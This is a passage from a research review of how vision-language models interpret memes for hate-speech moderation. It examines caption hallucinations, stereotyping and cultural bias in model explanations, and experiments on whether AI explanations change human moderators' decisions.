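The models did almost as well on irony without the picture, but they needed it for anthropomorphism, so text does not dominate in every case. Relying on the text is reasonable when the irony is in the words. It fails for memes like the one about the scenic route, where the words are cheerful and only the traffic jam makes them sarcastic. mPLUG-Owl may have made this kind of mistake with the Pride march meme. It noticed the rainbow flags but took the subject of its interpretation, mental illness, from the overlaid text.

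The format of a meme may also prompt models to find figurative meaning. Zhou and colleagues' models assigned more kinds of figurative meaning to whole memes than to the text or picture alone, even when the memes had none according to the reference labels. The researchers take this as a sign that models associate the meme format with hidden meaning. A whole meme also gives a model more material to interpret, so the format may not be the only reason.

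Many memes reuse a familiar picture that has a conventional meaning. A newcomer can't tell from the "Success Kid" photograph alone that people use it to celebrate small victories. A model that hasn't learned the convention has to interpret the picture without it. Learning the convention isn't always enough, though. Gemma 3 12B named the meme in its explanation but still interpreted it as sarcasm, and GPT-4o mini misread a neutral stock format as an insult. These individual cases don't show how often conventions cause errors.

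Irony is especially hard for a model that favours likely continuations. The words "family trip in Mexico" usually introduce a holiday, so the model is inclined to read them literally and miss the cruel joke about migrants. Qwen2-7B caught only 34% of hateful memes in the zero-shot test, which Chowdhury and colleagues attribute to literal reading. Their examples fit that explanation, but the model may have missed many of the other memes because it lacked background knowledge.

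A single word can also lead a model to label a harmless meme hateful, as may have happened with the meme that contained the word "Jewish". Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier research on text classifiers that were too sensitive to such terms. Their own prompt may have added to the problem by asking for the label first. After writing "hateful", a model has to give a reason, and the research on snowballing suggests that it may invent one. The word may therefore have triggered the label, which then led the model to invent the claim about derogatory language. Both steps are plausible, but the study did not test them.

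### How a wrong caption becomes an accusation

These causes can combine in a system like IntMeme, where a model first writes a caption and then uses it to interpret the meme. In an invented example, a photograph shows a man in a turban waiting at a bus stop with a folded umbrella, and the overlaid text, "Ready for the weekend", is a joke about the weather.

The umbrella is long, dark and partly hidden, and the model's caption reads "a man in a turban holding a rifle". The second prompt contains this caption and an instruction, like IntMeme's, to explain the message and "any potential bias". With a rifle in the caption, "Ready for the weekend" sounds like a threat. The model writes that the meme portrays men in turbans as violent and reinforces a harmful stereotype. There is no rifle in the meme, and the model supplied the only association between turbans and violence, but its explanation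 is coherent and sounds responsible because it criticizes prejudice. The next section discusses where such associations come from.

Experiments support parts of this chain, but not all of it.

| Step | What experiments show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| The caption turns the umbrella into a rifle. | Models sometimes mistake objects for similar ones, though the newest rarely do so in ordinary photographs. | How often this happens in captions of memes |
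| The interpretation keeps the rifle. | Small models from 2024 and earlier carried false statements from a conversation into later answers. | Whether a caption in IntMeme's prompt has the same effect, and whether newer models would correct it |
| The request for bias produces an accusation. | Questions that assume an absent object make models more likely to describe it. | Whether asking about bias makes models more likely to invent a prejudice |

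The last step is the weakest. The word "any" in Hee and Lee's prompt lets the model answer that there is no bias, whereas a model asked about the logo on a cap that isn't in the image can't give a similar answer without challenging the question. The prompt would be much more loaded if it were "What prejudice does this meme express?" mPLUG-Owl is also instructed to use the meme's visual elements as well as its words, so it has a chance to correct the caption.

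A fairly simple experiment could test the second and third steps. Researchers could give a model harmless memes with either a correct caption or one containing a single wrong object, with and without the request to look for bias. If the wrong captions led to more accusations, this would suggest that caption errors carry over into the interpretation. If the request for bias led to more accusations even with correct captions, the wording of the prompt would be a separate cause.

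## How can a wrong interpretation reinforce a stereotype?

In the bus stop example, a model mistook an umbrella for a rifle and then wrote that the meme portrayed men in turbans as violent. The mistaken object alone could not have produced that sentence. The model also had to connect turbans with violence, and the sentence would do little damage unless someone relied on it. Hee and Lee warned only briefly that inaccurate interpretations could perpetuate stereotypes. Spelled out, the argument behind their warning has five premises:

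1. Models associate social groups with particular traits, jobs and behaviour.
2. When a picture is unclear, these associations fill the gap.
3. The model states the result as fact.
4. A person or another program acts on it.
5. Acting on it repeats the association or enforces it.

Researchers have tested some of these premises separately, mostly with ordinary photographs. None of the studies measured how much hallucinated interpretations of memes contribute to stereotyping, so the argument as a whole remains untested.

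### Do models associate groups with particular traits?

Ordinary photographs make it hard to test whether a model is stereotyping by race or gender. If it guesses a higher salary for a white man in a suit than for a Black woman in an apron, the clothes may explain the difference. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation by editing only the face and keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations, from cook to chief executive, and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders.

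The researchers showed each model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, which appeared more educated, and which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the pictures the second time, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same person both times.

The table shows how often the favoured group won, averaged over all 45 pairings of the ten groups. The percentages are calculated from the average deviations from an even split that Chen and colleagues report. If the models had chosen at random, the group that happened to win more often in a pairing would have won about 56% of the comparisons.

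| Model | Income (%) | Education (%) | Comfortable to approach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 89 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88 | 75 | 79 |

The models favoured men over women when comparing portraits on income. White men often won these comparisons, and Black women frequently lost to almost every other group. The models favoured women when choosing whom the user would rather approach. In a separate test with one portrait at a time, all four models put men in higher salary brackets than women. When the models recommended salaries based on a portrait and a short biography, changing only the face could change the recommendation, and the gaps were largest for chief executives.

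The biases in these results varied with the question format and the occupation. GPT-5 tended to pick the man as better educated when it compared two people, but it gave women the higher education levels when it saw one portrait at a time. Race gaps in recommended salaries shrank or reversed in some occupations. The questions were also artificial, since a face doesn't reveal a salary and a moderation prompt would not include a question about who earns more. The researchers had to discard 19% of the paired comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

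The objection shows that the direction of the bias is hard to predict, but it does not explain away the effect of the face, the only thing the researchers deliberately changed. For a platform, an unpredictable bias may be worse than a consistent one, because no simple correction would remove it.

### What fills the gap when a picture is unclear?

The faces in that experiment were all clearly visible. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied pictures that give no clue to a person's gender. They generated 60 images of faceless figures at work for each of 15 occupations, and a person checked every image for visible signs of gender. They then tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which newer models have since overtaken.

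When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. The fourth, LLaVA-v1.6, sometimes did, and usually called the figure a man. It did so for 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners. When asked to guess male or female, all four models answered "male" far more often.

| Occupation | Women among US workers (%) | "Male" guesses, lowest and highest of the four models (%) |
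|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88–98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72–97 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12–40 |

The experiment supports the second premise in that the models strongly favored one answer even though the pictures did not settle it. But it also provides the best objection to that premise. When the models could describe the picture freely, most did not specify the person's gender, and when they had to choose one, they often went against the stereotype for the job. A model that calls a faceless hairdresser a man is applying a broader assumption that an unspecified person is male, rather than the stereotype that hairdressers are women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare this assumption to a well-documented human habit.

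The job stereotype was still present inside the models. To measure it, the researchers took the internal numbers for each part of a picture and found the 20 closest entries in a list of gendered words such as "father" and "wife". If f of those words were female and m were male, the score for that part was

(f − m) / 20

For example, 14 female words and 6 male ones give a score of 0.4. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female midway through the models' processing, then fell sharply towards the end. For firefighters and construction workers, the scores leaned male throughout. When the researchers added a "female" pattern to a model's internal numbers, the model's guess changed from male to female, but a random pattern of the same size did not have this effect. The association therefore seems to influence the answer. The scores are less certain, because they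 depend on one method of matching parts of pictures to words.

Models probably learn these associations from their training data before instruction training. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed the same pattern in a milder form. A detail as small as a pink hat roughly halved the male lean for a construction worker, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for a nurse. The researchers think the models learned this from pictures in which pink and femininity appear together. Nobody has a full explanation for the male default. The late fall in female scores seems to depend on the presence of a picture. When the researchers supplied only the names of jobs such as nurse and florist, the female lean grew stronger towards the end of processing.

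For memes, much may depend on how directly the prompt requires an answer. A model can respond to "Describe this meme" without stating a person's group, but "Which group does this meme attack?" makes it more likely to name one.

### Did early models explain memes fairly?

Neither of those experiments used memes, but Zhong and Baghel (2024) did in *Multimodal Understanding of Memes with Fair Explanations*. They took memes from four existing collections and asked LLaVA 1.5 and MiniGPT-4 what the person who posted each one was trying to convey. Both models date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

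One study first used software that scores text for toxicity, and counted an explanation as biased if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. On 1,518 political memes, the software flagged 28 to 30 of LLaVA's explanations and 38 to 57 of MiniGPT-4's, depending on the prompt, which is less than 4% in every case. But toxicity software detects abusive language, and a stereotype can be expressed politely. The software might flag an explanation that quotes a slur in order to condemn it, and pass one that calmly describes a group as dangerous.

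Graduate students read some of the explanations. Their counts cover 100 explanations of 40 memes that the researchers had not selected for signs of bias. The students judged 28 of these explanations biased, and in 14 of the 28 the bias concerned a particular "entity or group or gender". Another 30 were wrong but showed no bias.

The 14 cases are the closest these studies come to a count of stereotyping in meme explanations, but they don't give a reliable rate. An "entity" could be a politician, the sample was small, and each student rated only the memes they knew best. Zhong and Baghel also used "bias" very broadly. In one of their examples, people are running from a bomb labelled "Democracy", and LLaVA described a group united by a shared purpose. Zhong and Baghel counted this as a bias towards common visual features and the positive sense of a word, but it is an ordinary misreading that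 doesn't demean anyone.

Another of their examples closely resembles the umbrella that was mistaken for a rifle. The picture shows a muscular man with a tattooed arm holding a sign about metaphors. LLaVA's caption added a hammer that wasn't in the picture. When the researchers put this caption into the prompt for the explanation, LLaVA used the hammer as evidence about the man's character, writing that it and the tattooed arm suggested "a strong, artistic, or rebellious personality". This is a single case from an old model, but IntMeme used the same procedure of feeding the model's own caption into its interpretation.

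### From a sentence to a decision

The third premise is that a model states its result as fact. Claude 3 Haiku did so with the harmless meme containing the word "Jewish", writing without qualification that it "promotes harmful prejudice". But models sometimes qualify their interpretations. In Hee and Lee's two published interpretations, mPLUG-Owl wrote that the message "seems to be" one thing and "could be interpreted" as another. These qualifications would not have helped a moderator much, because they appeared both in the interpretation the researchers considered good and in the badly wrong one about the Pride march.

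The fourth premise is easiest to support for software. When Hee and Lee examined the meme about "white kids dreaming", the words that most influenced IntMeme's classifier included "dangerous" and "violence", which came from the vision-language model's description of a stereotype. If the model invented the same description for a harmless meme, those words could push the classifier towards labelling it "hateful" too, unless the classifier's other input, the meme itself, outweighed them. A human moderator can also check the picture.

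A paragraph that one moderator reads and forgets can hardly do much to spread a stereotype, particularly if it condemns prejudice, so the fifth premise is also open to a reasonable objection. But some interpretations are reused or shown to more people. ByteDance stores its model's captions for other filters to use, and a platform might send an explanation to the user whose post it removed. A model used across a platform can also make the same association every time a similar picture appears, so it can affect many more posts than one prejudiced moderator.

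The argument that a wrong interpretation can enforce a stereotype is therefore stronger than the argument that it can reinforce one through repetition. A platform that removes posts because of a false association enforces that association even if nobody reads the explanation. The argument about repetition depends on readers coming to believe the stereotype more strongly, which none of these studies tested.

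### Four ways to bring a stereotype into an interpretation

A model can misidentify the target of a meme. Pan and colleagues' system interpreted a meme about President Biden as being about the LGBTQ+ community, which brought that group into a dispute that did not concern it. The Pride march interpretation, in contrast, left out the people the meme insulted.

A model may also guess a person's group or role from their appearance. Suppose a meme shows a white man and a Black woman in an office with the words "When the boss finally approves your holiday". Nothing in the picture shows who the boss is. Given how the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment judged income, a model might well choose the man. If it then says that he approved the woman's holiday, it has added a racial and gender hierarchy to a joke about holidays. That explanation contains no insult, so toxicity-detection software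 would probably miss it.

Third, a model may attribute prejudice to a harmless meme because the meme mentions a group. Besides the meme with the word "Jewish", *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an Arabic example. The meme jokes about a couple's argument, with a line that translates literally as "You made me hate girls". In colloquial Arabic this is a harmless exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating". Machine translation into English was accurate word for word but lost the tone, and a model labelled the translated meme hateful. The researchers attribute this to safety training that makes models react to the word "hate" next to the name of a protected group.

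Finally, a model can state a stereotype as though it were true. Pan and colleagues' language model came close to this when it missed an allusion to terrorism and explained the word "plane" by assuming that Middle Eastern people are wealthy. This kind of error is the hardest to define, because a good explanation of a hateful meme often has to state a stereotype too.

### Mentioning a stereotype without endorsing it

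*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that hateful memes combine an assumed judgement about who is good and who is bad with a false claim. One meme in the paper puts the words "good guy police officer, capturing them young" on a picture of a white officer shaking hands with a Black child. The assumed judgement is that the officer is good and the child is bad, and the false claim is that Black children are naturally criminal.

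An explanation that left out the false claim would be useless to a moderator, since the picture shows only a friendly handshake. A filter that deleted every sentence connecting a group with a bad trait would delete the explanations that moderators need most. The paper's definition fits memes built on a stereotype, which an interpreter cannot explain without mentioning the stereotype. It does not fit every hateful meme, since a joke that ridicules a sick child, for instance, may not claim anything false.

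Two questions can separate mention from endorsement:

- Could someone who rejects the stereotype accept the sentence as true?
- Does the meme actually convey that stereotype?

If both answers are yes, the sentence only mentions the stereotype. The table shows the answers for four invented sentences about the police meme.

| Sentence | Could someone who rejects the stereotype accept it? | Does the meme convey the stereotype? | Result |
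|---|---|---|---|
| The meme implies that Black children are criminals. | Yes | Yes | Mention |
| The meme points out that Black children are often criminals. | No | Yes | Endorsement |
| The officer is catching a criminal early. | No | Yes | Endorsement |
| The meme implies that Black people are lazy. | Yes | No | False attribution |

Looking for a phrase such as "the meme" is not enough, as the second sentence shows. "Points out" implies that the claim is true, so the sentence endorses the claim while seeming to attribute it to someone else. "Highlights" and "reminds us" often do the same. The last sentence endorses nothing, but like the turban interpretation, it attributes a prejudice to the meme that the meme doesn't contain.

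mPLUG-Owl's interpretation of the "white kids dreaming" meme passes the first question. The model wrote that the text "implies" something about white children, and it called the association of white people with violence stereotypical. The Pride march interpretation does less well, because its closing advice about people with mental disorders is relevant only if the marchers have them.

An explanation that Zhong and Baghel present as a success also fails this test. The meme shows a cartoon pig, representing the United States, with the words "I diagnose you with democracy". At first LLaVA missed the rest of the text. Once the researchers supplied it in the prompt, LLaVA wrote that the meme referred to the country's "history of destroying an entire country and stealing their oil". The researchers describe the bias as removed. But a reader who rejects the accusation could not accept that sentence,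 because the word "history" presents the accusation as fact. The accusation is against a state, so it isn't a stereotype about a social group, but the same wording would also present a stereotype as fact.

A platform could ask moderators or a second model to answer the two questions. The first requires only careful reading, but the second requires understanding the meme. The test also covers only the wording, so even if every sentence passes, a reader might remember the trait and forget who claimed it.

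### Do some groups bear more of the errors?

Whether a label is wrong can depend on who judges it. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) took 300 memes from an English-language website and translated them into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five people in each of five countries then labelled every meme in their own language. On average, two countries agreed on 74% of the memes, and the United States and India agreed on only 67%. Groups that mixed annotators from all five countries agreed on 79%, so nationality explains part of the disagreement.

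Annotators' judgments sometimes differ because of local knowledge. Only German annotators considered a meme with the words "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. Events in the city on New Year's Eve 2015 led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and set off a dispute about refugees.

Bui and colleagues then had five large models, since superseded, label the memes zero-shot. Agreement was highest with the American annotators in 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and input, and lowest with the Indian annotators in 30. On the English versions, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian. Writing the prompt in a country's main language did not meaningfully improve agreement with that country's annotators, and naming the country in the prompt generally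 reduced it slightly.

The researchers conclude that the models have a strong cultural bias towards the United States. Some of the gap may instead arise because American annotators labelled the fewest memes hateful, 51% compared with 63% in China. A model that rarely uses the label would match their labels more often whatever its cultural bias. But this can't explain the whole gap, because German and Indian annotators labelled almost the same share hateful, 59% and 60%, and GPT-4o's labels still matched the Germans' much more often.

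Testing models on translated American memes reveals little about how they handle memes that people in other countries make for themselves, so Wang, Ren and colleagues used existing sets of memes from six language communities. The table shows zero-shot results for two of their models with English prompts. A false alarm is a harmless meme that the model labelled hateful, and a miss is a hateful one that it did not. The table omits German, whose rates appear to be based on only eight harmless memes.

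| Memes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, misses (%) | GPT-4o mini, false alarms (%) | GPT-4o mini, misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 50 | 22 | 14 |
| Bengali | 6 | 70 | 18 | 50 |
| English | 22 | 52 | 45 | 30 |
| Italian | 6 | 54 | 25 | 35 |
| Spanish | 12 | 30 | 17 | 45 |

Wang, Ren and colleagues warn that models aligned with Western norms may remove harmless posts from other cultures and leave up hateful ones. Gemini missed 70% of the hateful Bengali memes, which is consistent with the second part of that warning. The table doesn't support the first part, because both models raised the most false alarms on English memes. That comparison is doubtful, though, because each dataset defines hate differently, and the English one comes from Hateful Memes, whose makers deliberately included harmless memes that resemble hateful ones.

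The clearest sign of unfair false alarms was that GPT-4o mini's false alarm rate on Arabic memes rose from 22% with an English prompt to 57% with an Arabic one. After reading the outputs, the researchers concluded that the model was reacting to sensitive words in the local language even when the context was harmless or sarcastic. Giving the model one worked example for each label reduced the rate to 10%, but misses rose from 7% to 36%.

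For English memes, the English prompt and the "native" prompt should be the same, yet the study reports a false-alarm rate for GPT-4o mini of 45% with the first and 29% with the second. The increase for Arabic is about twice as large as this unexplained gap, but smaller differences in the study mean little.

There is less evidence about identity words in particular. In Chowdhury and colleagues' zero-shot test, LLaVA-7B labelled 34% of the harmless memes hateful, GPT-4o mini 23% and Qwen2-7B 14%. They don't report separate rates for harmless memes that do and don't mention a group, so we can't tell from these figures how many false alarms identity words caused, and the "Jewish" meme remains only an example. The Hateful Memes dataset would be good for testing this, because many of its harmless memes have exactly the same words as a hateful one.

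### Representational harm and wrongful removal

Uneven false alarms harm people by keeping others from seeing their posts. Representational harm comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or false way, and it can occur even if no post is removed. A platform can estimate wrongful removals by counting false alarms on harmless memes about each group, but to find representational harm, someone has to read the interpretations, including those that came with a correct label.

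Comparing pictures that differ only in the face, as Chen and colleagues did, would help show whether a model adds stereotypes of its own. But with memes, the comparison is fair only when the person's group has nothing to do with the joke, such as in a meme about a driver stuck in traffic. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* points out that if the child in the police meme were white, the meme would probably seem less hateful. A model should therefore interpret the two versions differently, and the difference would not be evidence of bias.

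The two harms can occur separately. With the Pride march meme, IntMeme's label was right, so removing the post would have been justified, but the interpretation still misrepresented the marchers. With the "Jewish" meme, neither model's interpretation demeaned Jewish people, and both included criticism of prejudice against them. The harm would have been the removal of a harmless post. If the word "Jewish" itself triggers the label, users who often mention the group, including Jewish users joking about their own lives, are the most likely to lose harmless posts.

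## Do wrong interpretations change moderators' decisions?

Wrong interpretations could change moderators' decisions through overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output from an AI system, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A moderator who reads that a meme shows a man with a rifle can look at the picture, see that he is holding an umbrella and ignore the interpretation. If moderators always did this, wrong interpretations would waste their time but rarely affect a decision.

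No published experiment appears to have had professional moderators judge memes with the help of a current model's interpretations. The closest evidence comes from text posts, and it is mixed.

### An experiment with 100 tweets

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could change people's minds about a tweet. The team included Hee and Lee, who published IntMeme two years later. The explanations came from GPT-3, a text-only model that is long out of date.

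The tweets came from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post. The researchers took 25 tweets for each possible split of the votes, from unanimously hateful to unanimously non-hateful. They asked GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and also why it was not, whatever its real label. In a second version of the prompt, they asked it to reason step by step. In a third, they asked only for the tweet's context. All the prompts were few-shot, with four worked examples.

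The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States through crowdwork websites. Three different people judged each tweet in each of eight conditions, rating it from 1 (non-hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table shows the average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no explanation.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled non-hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
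|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Short, argues that it is not | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Both short explanations | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step by step, argues that it is not | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step explanations | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82* | 4.05 |

Every significant shift in ratings after a one-sided GPT-3 explanation was toward the side the explanation supported. A short accusation raised the ratings of non-hateful tweets by about half a point, and a short defence lowered them by almost as much.

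Participants also rated the explanations, and seem to have found false accusations harder to spot than false defences. On average, they gave short accusations 3.70 out of 5 for soundness when the tweet was hateful and 3.49 when it was not. Short defences scored 3.14 for non-hateful tweets and 2.35 for hateful ones. If the same is true of memes, a moderator would be more likely to notice when an interpretation misses an insult than when it invents one. But some tweets labelled non-hateful contained slurs, which would make any accusation look more reasonable.

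### What does "roughly 20%" mean?

Wang, Hee and colleagues write that GPT-3's explanations can cause people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They counted ratings of 1 and 2 as "non-hateful" and ratings of 4 and 5 as "hateful", then gave each tweet the label chosen by the majority of its three raters. They called a tweet misclassified if this label differed from the majority label of the three raters who had seen no explanation.

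The figure compares the answers of people who saw the explanation with those of different people who judged the same tweet without it. It therefore doesn't measure how often people changed their minds. It also doesn't measure how often they were wrong, because their answers weren't compared with the dataset's label. A tweet can count as misclassified even if the explanation led people to the right answer.

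One example in the paper is a tweet suggesting that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. The dataset labels it non-hateful. Without an explanation, three people rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others read GPT-3's argument that the tweet downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology, and rated it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority label became "hateful". Yet they rated the argument's persuasiveness only 2 out of 5 on average. The argument may have influenced them anyway, or perhaps two of them would have found the tweet hateful without it.

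Groups this small would sometimes disagree even if nobody saw an explanation. If each person has a probability p of calling a tweet hateful, the probability that most of a group of three will do so is

q = 3p² − 2p³

and two separate groups reach different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). For a tweet that two-thirds of people consider hateful, q is about 0.74, and the groups would disagree 38% of the time. Half of the 100 tweets had split votes in the dataset. If opinion on all of those were divided two to one, chance alone would give about 19 of them a different label.

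This is only a rough illustration, since three votes are a poor guide to wider opinion and participants could also choose a neutral 3. The real rate of chance disagreement is unknown because the study had no second group without explanations. Chance seems to have played a part, since many labels differed with the pairs of short explanations even though these barely moved the average ratings. The shifts in the averages are better evidence that one-sided explanations influenced people, but they don't show how many wrong decisions would follow.

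### Do professionals resist wrong explanations?

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 text posts: 800 without explanations, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with structured explanations. A structured explanation highlights words in the post and tags them, for example as the target or as a dehumanizing comparison.

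The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the general descriptions made no difference. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured explanations. Most said they looked at the general descriptions only when in doubt.

The researchers had also planted errors in each set of 800 posts, so that 80 harmless posts came with an explanation of why they broke the rules and 80 hateful ones came with a wrong explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on these posts.

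That is encouraging, but the wrong explanations may have been easier to resist than a wrong interpretation of a meme. The structured ones contained no argument, and a moderator could check a highlighted phrase by reading the post. The researchers also told the moderators to judge the post and not the explanation. Every planted error still indicated a violation, so the experiment doesn't show how moderators respond when an explanation makes a hateful post look harmless.

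Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, got similar results from 100 crowdworkers judging short texts. The workers were right 79% of the time with tags that marked the writer's intent, such as a threat, and 67% of the time without tags. Random tags left accuracy almost unchanged at 66%, but people took about 11 seconds longer per text. The random-tag result doesn't contradict the results with GPT-3, because a random tag is easier to dismiss than a coherent paragraph.

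Research on written explanations in other fields is also mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, although visible inconsistencies could reduce this reliance. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study using law school entrance test questions, people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer.

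Explanations may expose errors when readers can check them against the material in front of them, which would reconcile these results. A logic-test question contains everything needed to answer it, but understanding a meme often takes outside knowledge, so a wrong name or a false backstory can go unnoticed. The Snapchat moderators told Calabrese and colleagues that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context made them unsure in their regular work. Moderators have the most reason to consult an interpretation in those cases, but they are also least able to check it. Nobody seems to have tested this account directly.

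People may also trust an explanation because it reads well. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked people to rate GPT's explanations of hate speech labels. They trusted explanations of wrong labels 96 to 98% as much as explanations of correct ones. But this was a master's thesis with only eight participants, so it is weak evidence.

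Experts can react in the opposite way. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15 AI researchers before and after showing them explanations of abusive language generated by four small open models, including Llama 2. Beforehand, more than half expected explanations to be highly useful. Afterwards, the average rating had fallen by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. Two of the 15 named cultural bias, such as stereotypes, as the most frequent error, and another two named hallucination. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would have made these experts' decisions better or worse.

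### Would showing both sides help?

Wang, Hee and colleagues recommend showing moderators an explanation of why a post is hateful alongside one of why it isn't. In their experiment, participants who saw such pairs gave average ratings close to those of the group that saw no explanations, but only the step-by-step pairs clearly reduced the number of changed labels.

Those pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them never scrolled to the end. Excluding these 69 people further reduced the number of changed labels but left some tweets with fewer than three ratings. Most people take around 40 seconds to read 173 words, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post.

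A more recent experiment gives stronger support for showing both sides. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report invented illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group had an AI assistant that suggested a single law with a reason. Another had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. For each person with an assistant, the researchers made the AI wrong about one post and right about another.

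| AI's advice | One suggestion with a reason (% correct) | Arguments for and against (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Wrong | 46.0 | 74.0 |

Wrong advice therefore lowered the first group's accuracy by about 41 percentage points and the second group's by only 8, even though the arguments in the second version still favoured the wrong law. When the AI was right, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, the single suggestion would produce better results overall only when the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time.

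People did worst when the AI suggested a law close to the correct one, and best when it suggested an irrelevant one. Similarly, a meme interpretation that names the wrong cricketer may be more dangerous than one that describes a different sport, because the error is more plausible.

Showing both sides made people slower, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the AI was right, and they didn't write better reasons for their reports. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but they showed no sign of greater restraint. All the posts with AI advice were illegal, so the experiment doesn't show whether either version would protect harmless posts.

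*Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) applies the same idea to Chinese memes, pairing an interpretation of each meme as harmful with one of it as harmless. But a model, rather than a person, uses the pair to make the decision.

### What is missing for memes

Studies of memes have mostly measured people's opinions of explanations. In Hee and Lee's study, for example, students rated how helpful the explanations were. The table compares these studies with the experiments on text.

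| Study | People | Material | Source of explanations | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hee and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Tweets | GPT-3 | Judgments of hatefulness |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Professional moderators | Text posts | Human annotations, some altered | Decisions and speed |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Short texts | Automatic tags | Decisions and speed |
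| Sekwenz and colleagues | Members of the public | Invented posts | AI assistant with planted errors | Choice of law |
| *You Know What I Meme* | 127 participants | Hateful memes | Crowdworkers or a machine | Perceived understanding |
| *MemeLogos* | Three annotators | Memes | A system built on a 2025 vision-language model | Quality of the reasoning |

*You Know What I Meme* (2023) found that people who lacked the relevant cultural knowledge felt they understood hateful memes better when crowdworkers had written and checked the explanations in several stages than when the explanations were machine-generated. But people can feel they understand a meme and still misjudge it, and a convincing false explanation could also make them feel they understand it.

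Newer meme systems use better models, but their evaluations still don't show whether a moderator who read the output would make fewer mistakes. In *MemeLogos* (2026), annotators rated the reasoning for 1,000 memes on faithfulness, sufficiency and fit with the relevant rule. Xu and colleagues present their system as a moderation tool but tested it on benchmarks.

### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

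Combining the studies probably wouldn't give a reliable error rate. Of Hee and Lee's 150 interpretations, 44% scored 3 or below for accuracy, and GPT-3's explanations supposedly led people to misclassify 20% of tweets. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that interpretations would cause wrong decisions on about 9% of memes, but the 20% figure is for tweets, not memes.

That number would be meaningless because the 44% doesn't count false interpretations and the 20% doesn't count wrong decisions. The researchers also had GPT-3 argue for whichever side they had chosen, whereas mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP were used to interpret memes. And every meme in Hee and Lee's ratings was hateful, so a moderator could reach the right decision even with a bad interpretation.

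The multiplication also ignores the benefit of good interpretations. Suppose a share b of interpretations is bad. If e stands for the share of wrong decisions that moderators make in each situation, then the overall change in errors is

b × (e_bad − e_none) + (1 − b) × (e_good − e_none)

Suppose moderators misjudge 15% of memes without an interpretation, 8% with a good one and 35% with a bad one. Interpretations would reduce total errors as long as fewer than about 26% of them were bad. If 20% were bad, the overall error rate would fall by 1.6 percentage points, but the rate on memes with bad interpretations would more than double. If those memes were mostly about one social group, moderators could make more errors on memes about that group even though the overall error rate fell.

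None of the studies reports these three error rates for memes. To measure them, researchers could show moderators the same memes with a correct interpretation, a wrong one or none, choosing at random who sees which. Using the same memes matters because those that models misinterpret are probably harder for people too.

### Through review, appeal and training data

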